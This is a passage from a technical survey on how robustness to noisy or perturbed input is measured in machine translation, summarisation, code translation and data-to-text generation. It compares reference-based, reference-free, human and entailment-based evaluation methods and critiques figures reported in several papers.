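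Bolding and colleagues argue that C-MTNT tests robustness better than the original MTNT because training models on text with errors improves their scores more on C-MTNT. They trained small translation models on clean text, and others on the same text plus copies with errors added to the source sentences. With spelling and capitalisation errors, the extra training raised French-to-English BLEU by 8.5% on MTNT and by 12.0% on C-MTNT.

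This argument is partly circular. The models learned to write clean translations because their training data contained no other kind, and clean translations score better against clean references. Bolding and colleagues reply that the gains were consistent across four kinds of added error, and smaller when GPT-3.5 cleaned the references without seeing the source text. Neither point removes the circularity, because all four kinds of error were in the source sentences and the translations stayed clean. The experiment shows that C-MTNT suits people who want clean output, but not whether they should want it.

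Translations should correct plain mistakes, as they do even under PFSMB's rules. A company that translates customer complaints for a database may also have no use for stretched vowels. But a moderator deciding whether a post is abusive needs the swear words, and a novelist's translator needs the dialect. Nishimwe and colleagues are right that the correct treatment depends on the purpose. Their position also covers Bolding and colleagues' case, because a user can choose full normalisation.

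### Scoring when several styles are acceptable

When style doesn't matter, Nishimwe and colleagues recommend using either a metric that needs no reference or several references that range from standard to very informal. When a particular style does matter, they recommend putting explicit guidelines in the prompt and comparing the output with references, ideally using a language model judge that is given the same guidelines.

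Their own results give some reason to doubt the first option. COMETKiwi, the reference-free metric they used, gave Gemma similar scores under most sets of rules. But Gemma's scores were lowest under the PFSMB rules, which preserve the most informal language, and usually lower than with no rules at all. Nishimwe and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the metric, citing Aepli and colleagues (2023), who found a bias towards standard spelling in dialects. Gemma's mistakes under those rules could also explain part of the drop, but we can't tell how much without human ratings. Either way, COMETKiwi is reasonable for scoring mildly informal translations but risky for scoring ones with spellings like "sry" and "plizz".

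Using several references would be safer, though more expensive. COMET accepts only one reference at a time. For some sentences, Bawden and Sagot had two Ukrainian translations, one for a male speaker and one for a female speaker, so they scored the output against each and kept the higher score. The same method would work for style, with one standard and one informal reference.

The second recommendation also tests how well a model follows instructions, so Tower would do badly at it even if it handled slang well. The judge is untested, because the experiments used only COMET, COMETKiwi and BLEU. It would need to both check the style and catch errors like "Thomas stopped".

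### Original post, cleaned post and reference together

For each sentence, RoCS-MT provides the original text, a version that Bawden corrected by hand, and professional translations. With all three, a researcher can measure how much translation quality degrades on real posts. Peters and Martins lacked this combination when they tested models on cleaned tweets.

Bawden and Sagot did this for systems in the 2023 WMT competition. These are some of their English-to-German COMET scores, converted to a 100-point scale. ONLINE-W and ONLINE-M are anonymous online systems.

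| System | Corrected text | Original text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.9 | 83.7 | 3.2 |
| NLLB | 83.7 | 78.3 | 5.4 |
| ONLINE-W | 89.2 | 80.9 | 8.3 |
| ONLINE-M | 84.7 | 71.4 | 13.3 |

ONLINE-W scored highest on the corrected text and GPT-4 on the original. NLLB was a point behind ONLINE-M on the corrected text but seven points ahead on the original. The corrected versions show that ONLINE-M did poorly on the original posts mostly because of their spelling.

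ONLINE-W's loss may be somewhat inflated. Its BLEU score on the corrected German text was 66, while no other system scored above 49. A lead that large could mean that the references are worded like ONLINE-W's output, perhaps because a translator used it despite instructions not to use machine translation. That would raise its score on the corrected text and make its loss larger. However, ONLINE-W also lost more than GPT-4 on COMETKiwi, which does not use references. The two systems had equal COMETKiwi scores on the corrected text, but ONLINE-W lost 4.2 points and GPT-4 lost 1.7.

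Because the references are in standard language, some of the measured loss comes from systems that understood the post but kept the writer's style. One comment complains that politics used to be "moooorrreeee poollliitte". GPT-4 translated the first word as "viiiieeeel", a stretched form of the German "viel" ("much"). That is a good translation by FooTweets's rules, but it doesn't match the RoCS-MT reference. Most of the other systems left the English words in the German sentence, which is wrong under any policy.

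Counting untranslated source words is one way to separate the two cases. ONLINE-M's German translations of the original text contained 0.74 more English source words per sentence than its translations of the corrected text, while GPT-4's contained slightly fewer. So ONLINE-M's large loss was at least partly a real failure.

The corrected text can also be easier to translate for reasons other than spelling. Bawden had the whole post for context and asked people who knew the subject, such as video gaming, when a comment was unclear. Her corrections can therefore settle meanings that may not be clear from the original sentence alone, which is all a system may receive. GPT-4 may have had a separate advantage, since its training data could have included the Reddit posts. Newer models may also have been trained on the published references.

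Bawden and Sagot also labelled the non-standard features in each sentence, so a researcher could calculate the loss separately for sentences with spelling errors and sentences with stretched words. The groups would overlap a lot, because more than half of the sentences have unusual capitals.

The translation policy determines how to use the three texts. If the aim is standard German, the original and the corrected comment should have the same translation, so one reference is enough. If the aim is to keep the writer's style, "more polite" and "moooorrreeee poollliitte" should have different translations. The original comment would then need its own reference, and someone would have to decide how many letters to add to "viel".

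## How is robustness measured in summarisation and other generation tasks?

A perturbation may make a model pick different facts for a summary without making the summary worse. A summary has to leave out most of the article, so two good summaries can differ in content as well as wording, unlike two good translations of a sentence, which differ only in wording.

An invented news article is about a bridge in Harbour Street that will close on Monday for six weeks while engineers replace its rusted cables. The reference summary is "harbour street bridge will close on monday for six weeks".

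| Summary | Text | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | the harbour street bridge will close on monday for repairs | 80 |
| Perturbed input, different facts | harbour street bridge to shut while engineers replace rusted cables | 30 |
| Perturbed input, wrong bridge | the station street bridge will close on monday for repairs | 70 |

The summary about the cables is sound, but its performance drop rate is 62.5%. The one that names the wrong bridge loses only 12.5%.

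A second reference that mentioned the cables would help here, but it would not help a summary that mentioned the bus diversion or the cost. If an article has eight facts worth including and a summary has room for three, there are 56 possible selections, not counting differences in wording. Some are better than others, but a single reference represents only one.

*Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (2026) warns that models' summaries can emphasise and omit different facts even when the input and other conditions stay the same. Robustness tests of summarisation therefore need a baseline of repeated runs on unaltered input, at least as much as tests of translation do.

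### Comparing summaries segment by segment

The wrong bridge is the kind of error that *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* sets out to prevent: one detail changes while the rest of the summary stays the same. Its training method, S2R2, compares the model's processing of clean and perturbed articles in small pieces:

1. Split the output into segments at punctuation marks.
2. Represent each segment by the average of the model's internal states over its tokens.
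3. Calculate a cost for each pair of segments, c = 1 − cosine similarity, which is 0 when the two representations point the same way.
4. Give the segments on each side equal shares of weight, and find the cheapest way to move all the weight from the clean side to the perturbed side. This procedure, called optimal transport, can match segments that have changed places.
5. For each clean segment u, multiply each share of weight it sends by the cost of that match, and add these up to get its drift, dᵤ.

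With U segments, the penalty is

L = (1/U) × Σ dᵤ + (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × dᵤ).

The left-hand term is the average drift. The other is a smooth version of the maximum, and a larger β brings it closer to the drift of the worst segment. With two segments and a β of 50, drifts of 0.05 and 0.05 give a penalty of 0.114, while drifts of 0.1 and 0 give 0.150. The average is the same, but the penalty is higher when one segment has all the drift. However, because the weight is shared among the segments, the same error produces only a fifth as much drift in a summary of ten segments as in one of two.

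During training, the model processes the same reference summary twice, once with the clean article as input and once with the perturbed article, and the penalty compares the two resulting sets of internal states. It never compares summaries that contain different facts, so the method needs no rule for whether a different selection of facts is acceptable.

S2R2 also limits how much training changes the model. It uses LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices, and it penalises large values in those matrices. The paper leaves testing each penalty separately to future work, so it is unclear how much of any benefit comes from the segments.

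The experiments used BART-base, Flan-T5-base and Mistral 7B, all now old, on news articles from CNN/DailyMail and XSum and on biomedical papers from PubMed. The comparison methods, R3F and SMART, penalise changes in the output as a whole. The perturbations were synonyms, paraphrases by another model, and "typos", which swapped letters and then deleted some words. Deleting words can change what an article says, so the "typos" do not reliably preserve its meaning.

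### A score that rises with any rewording

The paper evaluates the finished summaries with three measures, none of which looks at segments. One is the change in ROUGE-L. Another is the edit rate, the number of word edits that turn one summary into the other, relative to length. The third is Self-BERTScore. BERTScore matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, using embeddings, and Self-BERTScore applies it to the clean and perturbed outputs instead of to an output and a reference. The paper combines them as

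risk = 0.8 × (1 − Self-BERTScore) + 0.1 × |performance drop rate| + 0.1 × edit rate.

These are the results for BART trained with S2R2 on CNN/DailyMail. The last column applies the formula to each row.

| Perturbation | Change in ROUGE-L | 1 − Self-BERTScore | Edit rate | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and deletions | 0.0006 | 0.0717 | 0.1674 | 0.074 |
| Synonyms | 0.0015 | 0.0661 | 0.1548 | 0.069 |
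| Paraphrase | 0.0057 | 0.4470 | 0.8892 | 0.447 |

For paraphrase, the calculation is 0.8 × 0.4470 + 0.1 × 0.0057 + 0.1 × 0.8892 = 0.447. The risk is about six times as high as for typos, yet ROUGE-L changed by less than 1%. Nearly all of the 0.447 comes from differences between the two summaries. The score is the same whether the summaries are equally good but differ in wording or facts, or some got better and others got worse.

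The bridge summaries show the same problem. Turning the clean summary into the one about the cables takes eight edits in ten words, while changing it to name the wrong bridge takes one. Self-BERTScore tolerates synonyms better than the edit rate does, but "rusted cables" and "on monday" are not synonyms, so the score should still fall when a summary includes different facts.

Only the ROUGE-L term involves a reference, and its weight is 0.1. Because the term uses an absolute value, a gain in ROUGE-L raises the risk as much as an equal loss.

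The paper reports these average risks, where lower is better:

| Model and data | R3F | SMART | S2R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 0.583 | 0.182 | 0.197 |
| BART, XSum | 0.419 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Flan-T5, PubMed | 0.524 | 0.556 | 0.236 |
| Mistral, PubMed | 0.467 | 0.442 | 0.442 |

S2R2 has a clear lead only with Flan-T5. Its figure for Mistral seems to be a mistake, because it matches SMART's to four decimal places and does not follow from the formula. Applying the formula to the paper's averages gives 0.495, which would make S2R2 the worst of the three.

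The Flan-T5 result is also odd. The paper gives no ROUGE-L change for S2R2 under paraphrase, but the printed risk implies an average change of about 81% across the three perturbations. The changes for typos and synonyms are 32% and 16%, so the missing value would have to be about 196%. ROUGE-L cannot fall by more than 100%, so either the score nearly tripled and the formula counted the increase as a loss, or one of the numbers is wrong.

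The more convincing results come from data the models had not been trained on. After training on CNN/DailyMail, BART's risk on PubMed was 0.194 with S2R2 and 0.333 with SMART. After training on XSum, its risk on CNN/DailyMail was 0.270 with S2R2 and 0.339 with SMART. So S2R2 probably makes summaries steadier on new material. Nobody checked whether the summaries contained fewer wrong names or conclusions, though reducing those errors was the reason for working with segments.

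### Can a very low score fall?

Shomee, Maity and Medya (2025), in *PATENTWRITER*, had language models write a patent's abstract from its first claim, the sentence that defines what the patent protects. For a set of medical patents, they also perturbed the claims with typos, with substitute words chosen by a language model, and by swapping neighbouring words. These are GPT-4o's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

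| Claim | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Typos | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Substitute words | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Swapped words | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

They conclude that the perturbations do not affect the writing of the abstract, but the scores are too coarse to support that. BLEU is rounded to two decimals, so a fall from 0.06 to 0.05 could be a relative loss of anywhere from almost zero to 31%.

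ROUGE-L is less affected by rounding, but a factual error would barely change it. GPT-4o's abstracts averaged about 134 tokens and the human ones about 93. At those lengths, one wrong word lowers ROUGE-L by at most 2/(134 + 93), or about 0.009, and has no effect if the correct word would not have matched the reference anyway. If one abstract in ten named the wrong chemical, the average score would fall by less than 0.001.

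BERTScore barely separates good models from weak ones here. On the medical patents, GPT-4o scored 0.87 and a DeepSeek model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.85. A fall of 0.01 is half of that gap, which makes it hard to call negligible. Llama 2 matched or beat the much newer GPT-4.1 on every metric in every field, which suggests that the metrics mostly measure how closely an abstract's wording matches the claim's.

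The largest drop, which came from substituting words, may not be a fault. In one example, the software replaced "cationic surfactant" with "cationic wetting agent". A faithful abstract of the altered claim would use the new term, which would not match the original reference.

Shomee and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could identify a patent's field from its abstract. For medical patents, it was slightly more accurate with GPT-4o's abstracts (59%) than with the originals (56%). Running this test on the abstracts generated from perturbed claims would have been a better way to measure robustness, because it would have shown whether they were still useful for at least one task.

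### Code can be run

Computer programs also have many acceptable versions. One programmer might add up a list with a loop and another with a built-in function, so their code looks very different. But anyone can run both programs on the same lists and check the totals. So if a model translates a program from Java to Python, we can test whether the translation works, however it is written.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, used this to test six models, all since superseded. They perturbed the original programs in ways that keep their behaviour, for example by exchanging one kind of loop for another. Pass@1 is the share of translations that pass the tests at the first attempt, and RP@1 is the corresponding share under perturbation. The robustness drop is

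RD@1 = 1 − RP@1 / Pass@1.

| Model | Java to Python: Pass@1 | RP@1 | RD@1 | Python to Java: Pass@1 | RP@1 | RD@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.891 | 0.839 | 0.058 | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.058 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.862 | 0.796 | 0.078 | 0.803 | 0.748 | 0.069 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.824 | 0.760 | 0.078 | 0.746 | 0.697 | 0.066 |
| o3 | 0.889 | 0.784 | 0.118 | 0.821 | 0.740 | 0.099 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.852 | 0.739 | 0.133 | 0.795 | 0.716 | 0.100 |
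| Qwen3 235B | 0.880 | 0.765 | 0.131 | 0.558 | 0.384 | 0.383 |

The formula has the same form as the performance drop rate, but here a loss means that programs stopped working. For GPT-4o, about 6% of the translations from Java that would have passed no longer did, and word choice in the output could not have caused that loss.

Tests still do not show why a program failed. Qwen3's large drop from Python to Java came from breaking the required format. The instruction was to write a bare function, and the model often did not supply one that the testing software could run. Worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. The size of the drop also depends on how the scores are averaged over the five styles of prompt. The average Pass@1 and RP@1 imply a drop of 0.312 for Qwen3, not 0.383. Tests also cover only the inputs their writers thought of. *SoK* cites earlier work in which apparently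 correct programs failed once researchers added unusual cases.

The same study scored translation between Java and C# with BLEU instead of tests. On clean code, older models trained on the collection used for this task scored 79, while GPT-4o scored 28.5, largely because it had not learned the collection's style. When the perturbation altered identifiers, the names that programmers give to functions and variables, the older models lost 10% of their score and GPT-4o lost 17%. Two other similarity measures, one of them designed for code, made the language models look more robust than BLEU did.

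### Summaries of misheard speech

Researchers ask people or language models to judge the quality of summaries, because a summary can't be run and tested like code. Some of the most informative robustness experiments use transcripts of speech, where the noise comes from speech recognition errors. Researchers usually measure this noise by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

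In *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025) converted meeting transcripts to speech, added echo and office noise at several levels, and transcribed the recordings again. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, then summarised each version. A language model picked the better summary in each pair.

Based on this judge's choices, summaries became significantly worse at word error rates between 0.07 and 0.30, depending on the model. The judge chose for overall quality, so its choices do not show how many summaries contained false statements. Shapira and colleagues caution that a different metric could lead to different conclusions about the same summaries.

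Shapira and colleagues also repaired one class of words at a time. For GPT-4o-mini, repairing names helped most for the amount of repair, while repairing verbs helped little and repairing adverbs did not help. In the noisiest transcripts, repairing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs together cut the word error rate from about 0.9 to about 0.4. The judge much preferred the resulting summaries to those from unrepaired transcripts with the same error rate. The amount of noise is therefore a poor guide to how much a summary will suffer unless we know which words are affected.

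The measured effect of noise depended on the metric in *Afrispeech-Dialog* (Sanni, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2025), which recorded simulated medical consultations in African-accented English. Nine models summarised 20 of the consultations, once from human transcripts and once from automatic transcripts in which about 24% of the words were wrong. OpenAI's o1 graded each summary on whether it kept the important symptoms, diagnosis and treatment and avoided false information. It checked both kinds of summary against the human transcript.

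| Model | BERTScore, human transcript | BERTScore, automatic | Judge, human transcript | Judge, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 88.4 | 88.5 | 73.5 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.9 | 90.8 | 69.4 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 86.4 | 69.4 | 62.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.0 | 85.5 | 71.4 | 71.6 |

Llama's BERTScore did not change while the judge's score fell by 7 points, and GPT-3.5's BERTScore rose. The judge's scores fell for seven of the nine models, but with 20 consultations and one run each, the smaller changes could be due to chance.

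The references were part of the problem. Four clinicians rated summaries of the human transcripts without knowing who had written them. They gave the expert-written references 55 out of 100, GPT-4o's summaries 67 and Claude's 70. The experts had written briefly and left out details that the clinicians wanted. Adding those details would have improved a summary but made it less similar to the reference. The clinicians' ratings correlated well with the judge's (0.82), but the clinicians did not rate the summaries of automatic transcripts, where the losses occurred.

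Some transcription errors also make it unclear which part of the system is at fault. In an example from *Beyond WER* (2026), a patient has a dull ache in the ankle, but in the noisy transcript the speech software added a question about blood in the stool and the sentence "I take Metformin", a diabetes drug. A note that lists the drug is faithful to the transcript but wrong about the patient. Researchers evaluating the whole system should compare the note with what the patient said. If they are evaluating only the summariser, it is fairer to compare the note with the faulty transcript, perhaps giving credit for detecting that the sentence does not fit.

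Missing facts are harder to judge than invented ones. According to *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026), an earlier comparison of notes by language models found that the large majority of errors were omissions. But a summary has to leave things out, so somebody must decide which omissions matter. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the share of clinical notes with something worth reporting ranged from 27.8% to 96.5% depending on the standard. The paper's main finding is that language-model judges are better at checking what a note contains than at noticing what it lacks. If a perturbation causes a model to drop an allergy from a note, such a judge may well miss it.

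Human ratings are also uncertain. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) had two groups of annotators mark the errors in the same summaries. Their agreement was at most 0.34, on a scale where 1 means they marked exactly the same passages. Agreement between people and the model Gemma 3 was lower, at most 0.23.

### When the input contains false facts

In data-to-text generation, a model turns structured facts, such as an event and its date, into sentences. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, places and dates in true facts about Czech and Slovak subjects with others of the same type. These replacements deliberately change the meaning, so a faithful model should write the false version. They tested nine open models in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, which has about 25,000 speakers.

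In one of the clear errors, Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain but wrote 1620, the real date. This was an error because the model had been told to use only the facts supplied and keep every value exactly, though a reader might welcome the correction.

Such cases were uncommon. A language-model judge, Kimi K3, rated the faithfulness of each text from 1 to 5. False facts lowered the average rating by only 0.049, and by about 0.02 for the largest models. When DeepSeek V4 Pro judged the same texts, the drop was 0.177. On a human-labelled sample of the texts that was not used to tune the judge's instructions, agreement with the human labels was 0.71 for Kimi and 0.35 for DeepSeek, where 1 is perfect.

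Even the small loss Kimi measured may be too high. Kimi scored true facts 0.35 points more leniently than humans did, but false ones only 0.16 points more leniently. This 0.19-point difference is about four times the measured loss, so Kimi's extra leniency towards true facts could explain the whole loss.

When a user's question contains a false fact, the model should correct it. *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026) tests this with questions containing various factual errors. It reports how often the error completely misleads the model, how often the model corrects it, and a score from 1 (fully misled) to 5 (full correction with an accurate answer). A language-model judge was reliable on this task, with 0.94 agreement with people on accuracy and a 0.92 correlation on the five-point score. Comparing the model's answer with its answer to the error-free question would be a poor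 measure, because a good answer to the false version includes a correction that the other does not need.

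## How can a harmful change of meaning be told from harmless rewording?

A method for checking changed outputs can err by flagging a harmless rewording (a false alarm) or passing a real error (a miss). In the meeting example, the clean output was "the meeting was moved from tuesday to friday". A good method flags the reversal, "the meeting was moved from friday to tuesday", and passes the rewording, "the tuesday meeting has been postponed until friday". No BLEU cut-off can do both, because the reversal scores 58 and the rewording scores 0.

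Two figures describe how often a method goes wrong. Recall is the share of real errors that it flags, so low recall means many misses. Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors, so low precision means many false alarms. Precision can be low even for a fairly good method if most changes are harmless. Suppose a perturbation changes 100 outputs and makes 10 of them wrong. A method that flags 8 of those 10, along with a fifth of the 90 harmless changes, raises 26 alarms. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8/26, or 31%. Researchers often combine the two figures as

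F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is 44% here.

### Marking errors by hand

The most thorough method is to have a translator mark the errors. The standard scheme for this is Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. The annotator compares the translation with the source text, highlights each wrong stretch of words (a span), and gives it a category and a severity. Accuracy errors, such as mistranslations and omissions, change what the text says. Fluency and style errors, such as bad grammar or an unnatural phrase, usually leave the message intact. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, give the usual weights:

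MQM score = −5 × (number of major errors) − 1 × (number of minor errors).

The rewording has no errors and scores 0. The reversal scores −5 if the annotator marks "friday to tuesday" as one major error, or −10 if the annotator marks each day separately. Either way, MQM penalizes only the sentence whose meaning changed.

To measure degradation, the annotator marks both outputs for every sentence. Here is an invented test with five sentences:

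| Sentence | Errors in clean output | Errors in perturbed output | Clean score | Perturbed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Major: two days swapped | 0 | −5 |
| 2 | None | None, though most of the wording changed | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Minor: clumsy phrase | None | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | Major: wrong name | Major: the same wrong name | −5 | −5 |
| 5 | None | Two minor: missing comma, wrong article | 0 | −2 |
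| Total | | | −6 | −12 |

The loss is 6 points, or 1.2 per sentence. Sentence 2 loses no points despite its new wording, and sentence 4 adds nothing to the loss because it was already wrong. The list of errors is more useful than the total because it shows that the perturbation came with one new major error and two new minor ones, while one old minor error disappeared.

The weights are only a convention. Under them, five missing commas lose as many points as one error that sends people to a meeting on the wrong day. Some versions of the scheme, including the one used to train an early COMET, count a critical error as ten minor ones. If the swapped days were rated critical, the loss in the table would rise from 6 points to 11.

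Error span annotation (ESA) is a simpler scheme. Annotators mark error spans and their severity but not their categories, then set an overall score on a slider, where 0 means broken, 33 flawed, 66 good and 100 perfect. Without categories, a researcher can only roughly separate changes of meaning from clumsy phrasing, using severity as a guide.

### How far do annotators agree?

Lavie and colleagues had two ESA annotations for 14 language pairs. They treated one as correct and measured how closely the other matched it, character by character, giving half credit where the two disagreed only about severity. They scored automatic annotators the same way on those pairs and two more. The figures are averages over the language pairs.

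| Annotator | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 47.0% | 48.3% | 47.5% |
| GemSpanEval | 27.7% | 10.9% | 13.5% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 21.0% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| AIP | 9.8% | 20.2% | 11.6% |

GemSpanEval is a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained on past annotations, and xCOMET-XXL is a learned metric that marks error spans. Both missed nearly nine-tenths of what the human annotator had marked. AIP, which prompted two of OpenAI's reasoning models, missed less but raised more false alarms, although its prompt requested only high-confidence errors. Passages with long errors count for more in these figures. When every passage counts equally, AIP has the highest F1 of the automatic annotators at 30%, compared with 72% for the second human.

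Agreement between the human annotators was 93% for English to Maasai, where they often marked whole passages as wrong, but only about 12% for English to Japanese and English to Chinese. People evidently agree much more about very bad translations than about small, isolated errors. A strong model's translations into a major language mostly contain small errors, so annotators are likely to disagree most in the tests that matter for current models.

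As a precaution, the same annotator can score both outputs for a sentence without being told which came from the perturbed input. A strict annotator will then be strict about both, so subtracting one score from the other cancels out much of the strictness.

Newer language models may be better at marking translation errors. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, had professional translators mark errors in 225 machine-translated test items in nine languages. GPT-5.2 found 44% of the marked errors and had an F1 score of 55%, compared with F1 scores of 28% for xCOMET-XXL and 15% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.2's figures imply that roughly three-quarters of its marks matched a human one, so it missed errors more often than it marked ones the translators hadn't. The matching rule was more lenient than Lavie and colleagues',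 so the two studies' results aren't comparable. Thellmann and colleagues also used only one translator per language, so their study doesn't show how well a second translator would have scored.

### What extra references can repair

In the meeting example, a second reference prevented BLEU's false alarm about the rewording but did nothing about the reversal.

Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation*, measured the size of such false alarms. They used weather forecasts to test four systems that translate videos of German Sign Language into written German, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each system's translations. The researchers also scored the output against the original reference and ten paraphrases of it.

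| System | BLEU, original | BLEU, paraphrased | BLEU, eleven references | BLEURT, original | BLEURT, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signformer | 14.8 | 5.7 | 18.6 | 0.425 | 0.452 |
| SEM-SLT | 23.7 | 10.0 | 26.8 | 0.484 | 0.537 |
| SpaMo | 22.2 | 9.3 | 26.1 | 0.542 | 0.558 |
| TwoStream-SLT | 28.2 | 12.7 | 34.2 | 0.597 | 0.604 |

Paraphrasing cut BLEU to slightly less than half its original value, while the learned metric BLEURT rose slightly. chrF fell much less than BLEU, from 50.5 to 43.3 for TwoStream-SLT. If the paraphrases kept the meaning, nearly all of the drop in BLEU was due to harmless rewording. But nobody rated the paraphrases, so some may have changed the forecast's meaning.

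With eleven references, BLEU was higher than it had been for the original translations with one. Extra references tend to raise BLEU anyway, so the higher score may not mean that the gap between original and paraphrased translations has closed. A fair test would score the two sets separately against the same eleven references. The paper gives only one eleven-reference score per system, so it doesn't show how much of the gap would remain.

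References also have to be good. In the WMT competition that Lavie and colleagues studied, human raters ranked the professional English-to-Russian reference between ninth and eleventh out of 19 entries. chrF's correlation with human ratings was 0.15 lower in language pairs with poor references than in those with excellent ones. For GPT-4.1, which scored the translations without a reference, the difference was only 0.03. The languages differed in other ways too, but it makes sense that a metric that compares translations with a reference is less reliable when the reference is poor.

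### Do learned metrics catch planted errors?

A direct way to test a metric is to plant an error in a translation and check that the score falls, then make a harmless change and check that it doesn't. *MetaDocEval* (Dahan, Bawden and Yvon, 2026) does both with translations of whole documents from English into French, Spanish and German.

The harmless change splits a sentence in two at a comma. "The world evolves in a state of constant change, this is a reality" becomes "The world evolves in a state of constant change. This is a reality." One of the planted errors replaces a repeated word with a synonym, so that a French text that has been using "la crise" switches to "la tourmente" ("the turmoil"). The table shows how often each metric scored the original document above the changed one when it scored one sentence at a time. If the change had no systematic effect on a metric's scores, the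 original would score higher about half the time.

| Metric | Harmless split | Inconsistent synonym |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 95–97% | 79% |
| COMET | 76% | 64% |
| COMETKiwi | 68% | 38% |

Every metric penalised the harmless split more often than chance. The COMET metrics did so more often with longer context. With nine sentences at a time, COMET penalised the split in 89% of documents and COMETKiwi in 85%. These percentages count any fall in score, however small, so they show how often the metrics wrongly penalise the split but not by how much.

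BERTScore reached 79% for synonyms mostly because it penalised departures from the reference, not because it detected the inconsistency. The original word appeared in the reference in 56% of cases and the replacement in less than 5%. It is also debatable whether the synonym is an error. A newspaper reader would hardly mind "turmoil", but a lawyer would object if a lease called the same person first "the tenant" and then "the occupant".

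When Dahan and colleagues introduced gross errors by deleting or shuffling sentences, nearly every metric penalised the damage in 90% to 100% of documents when scoring one sentence at a time. Scoring longer passages diluted the error's effect on the score. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts a language model to list translation errors, penalised deletions in about 90% of documents when scoring one sentence at a time and 75% when scoring nine. Sentence length could also distort a metric's scores. The reference-free version of Google's MetricX-24 gave the better score to the document with a repeated sentence more than half the time.

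A reversed meaning within a sentence is harder to detect than a missing sentence, since most of the text stays the same. For example, COMET scores barely changed in response to the reversed idioms in Sun and colleagues' test. Lavie and colleagues report that in 2025 automatic evaluation systems were still vulnerable to text that is fluent but irrelevant to the source. Learned metrics therefore wrongly penalize rewording less often than BLEU does, but can easily miss a reversal like the one in the meeting example.

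### Entailment in both directions

Instead of comparing words, a researcher can test whether the two outputs make the same claims. Text A entails text B if B must be true whenever A is true. Let e(A, B) be a language model's or classifier's estimate of the probability that A entails B. Two texts mean the same only if each entails the other, so a suitable score for the outputs y and y′ is

equivalence = the smaller of e(y, y′) and e(y′, y).

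Taking the smaller value keeps a high probability in one direction from hiding a low one in the other. If the perturbed output leaves something out, the two probabilities might be 0.98 and 0.04. Their average is 0.51, but the smaller value, 0.04, shows that the texts are not equivalent.

This is what a perfect classifier would find for several changes to the meeting sentence:

| Perturbed output | Clean entails perturbed | Perturbed entails clean | Result |
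|---|---|---|---|
| the meeting was moved from friday to tuesday | No | No | Flagged |
| the tuesday meeting has been postponed until friday | Yes, on a normal reading | Yes | Passed |
| the meeting was moved to friday | Yes | No | Flagged |
| the meeting was moved from tuesday | Yes | No | Flagged |
| they shoved the meeting from tuesday to friday | Yes | Yes | Passed |

The test gets both the reversal and the rewording right, but only narrowly. "Postponed" implies a later date, whereas "moved from tuesday to friday" could mean the Friday before, so a very strict classifier would wrongly flag the rewording. A weak classifier could accept the reversal because it contains exactly the same words as the clean output.

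Two of the flagged sentences leave something out. Omitting "from tuesday" does little harm, since everyone still knows when to come, but without "to friday" they don't know the new day. Entailment detects both omissions but doesn't show which one matters.

It also passes changes of register and emphasis. "They shoved the meeting" would be out of place in a letter from a bank, but it reports the same event. "The treatment is slow but effective" and "The treatment is effective but slow" entail each other, but they might well give a patient different impressions.

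Like other comparisons of two outputs, the test can't show which version is right. To determine that, the researcher has to compare each with the source text or a reference.

### Asking both outputs the same questions

Another test of meaning is to write questions about the clean output, answer them from each text separately, and compare the answers.

| Question | Clean output | Reversal | Rewording |
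|---|---|---|---|
| What has changed? | the meeting | the meeting | the meeting |
| Which day was it on before? | Tuesday | Friday | Tuesday |
| Which day is it on now? | Friday | Tuesday | Friday |

The score is the share of matching answers, which is 1/3 for the reversal and 3/3 for the rewording. Unlike a single similarity score, this method also shows which facts changed.

The method can only detect changes that its questions cover. If the only question were "What has changed?", the reversal would get a perfect score. Questions based only on the clean output also miss anything the perturbed output adds, such as a false claim that the meeting is now in Paris, so it is safer to write questions about both outputs. Even then, few people would think to ask about politeness or emphasis.

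False alarms come mainly from comparing the answers. "Friday" and "the end of the working week" may mean the same day, but software can fail to match them, as Cho and colleagues often found. Summaries cause a different problem because two good ones may include different details. If one summary of the bridge closure mentions the rusted cables and the other mentions the six weeks, each will leave some questions written from the other unanswered. For summaries, it is better to write the questions from the article in advance and limit them to what any acceptable summary must contain, which requires deciding what the summary is for.

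### Language models as judges

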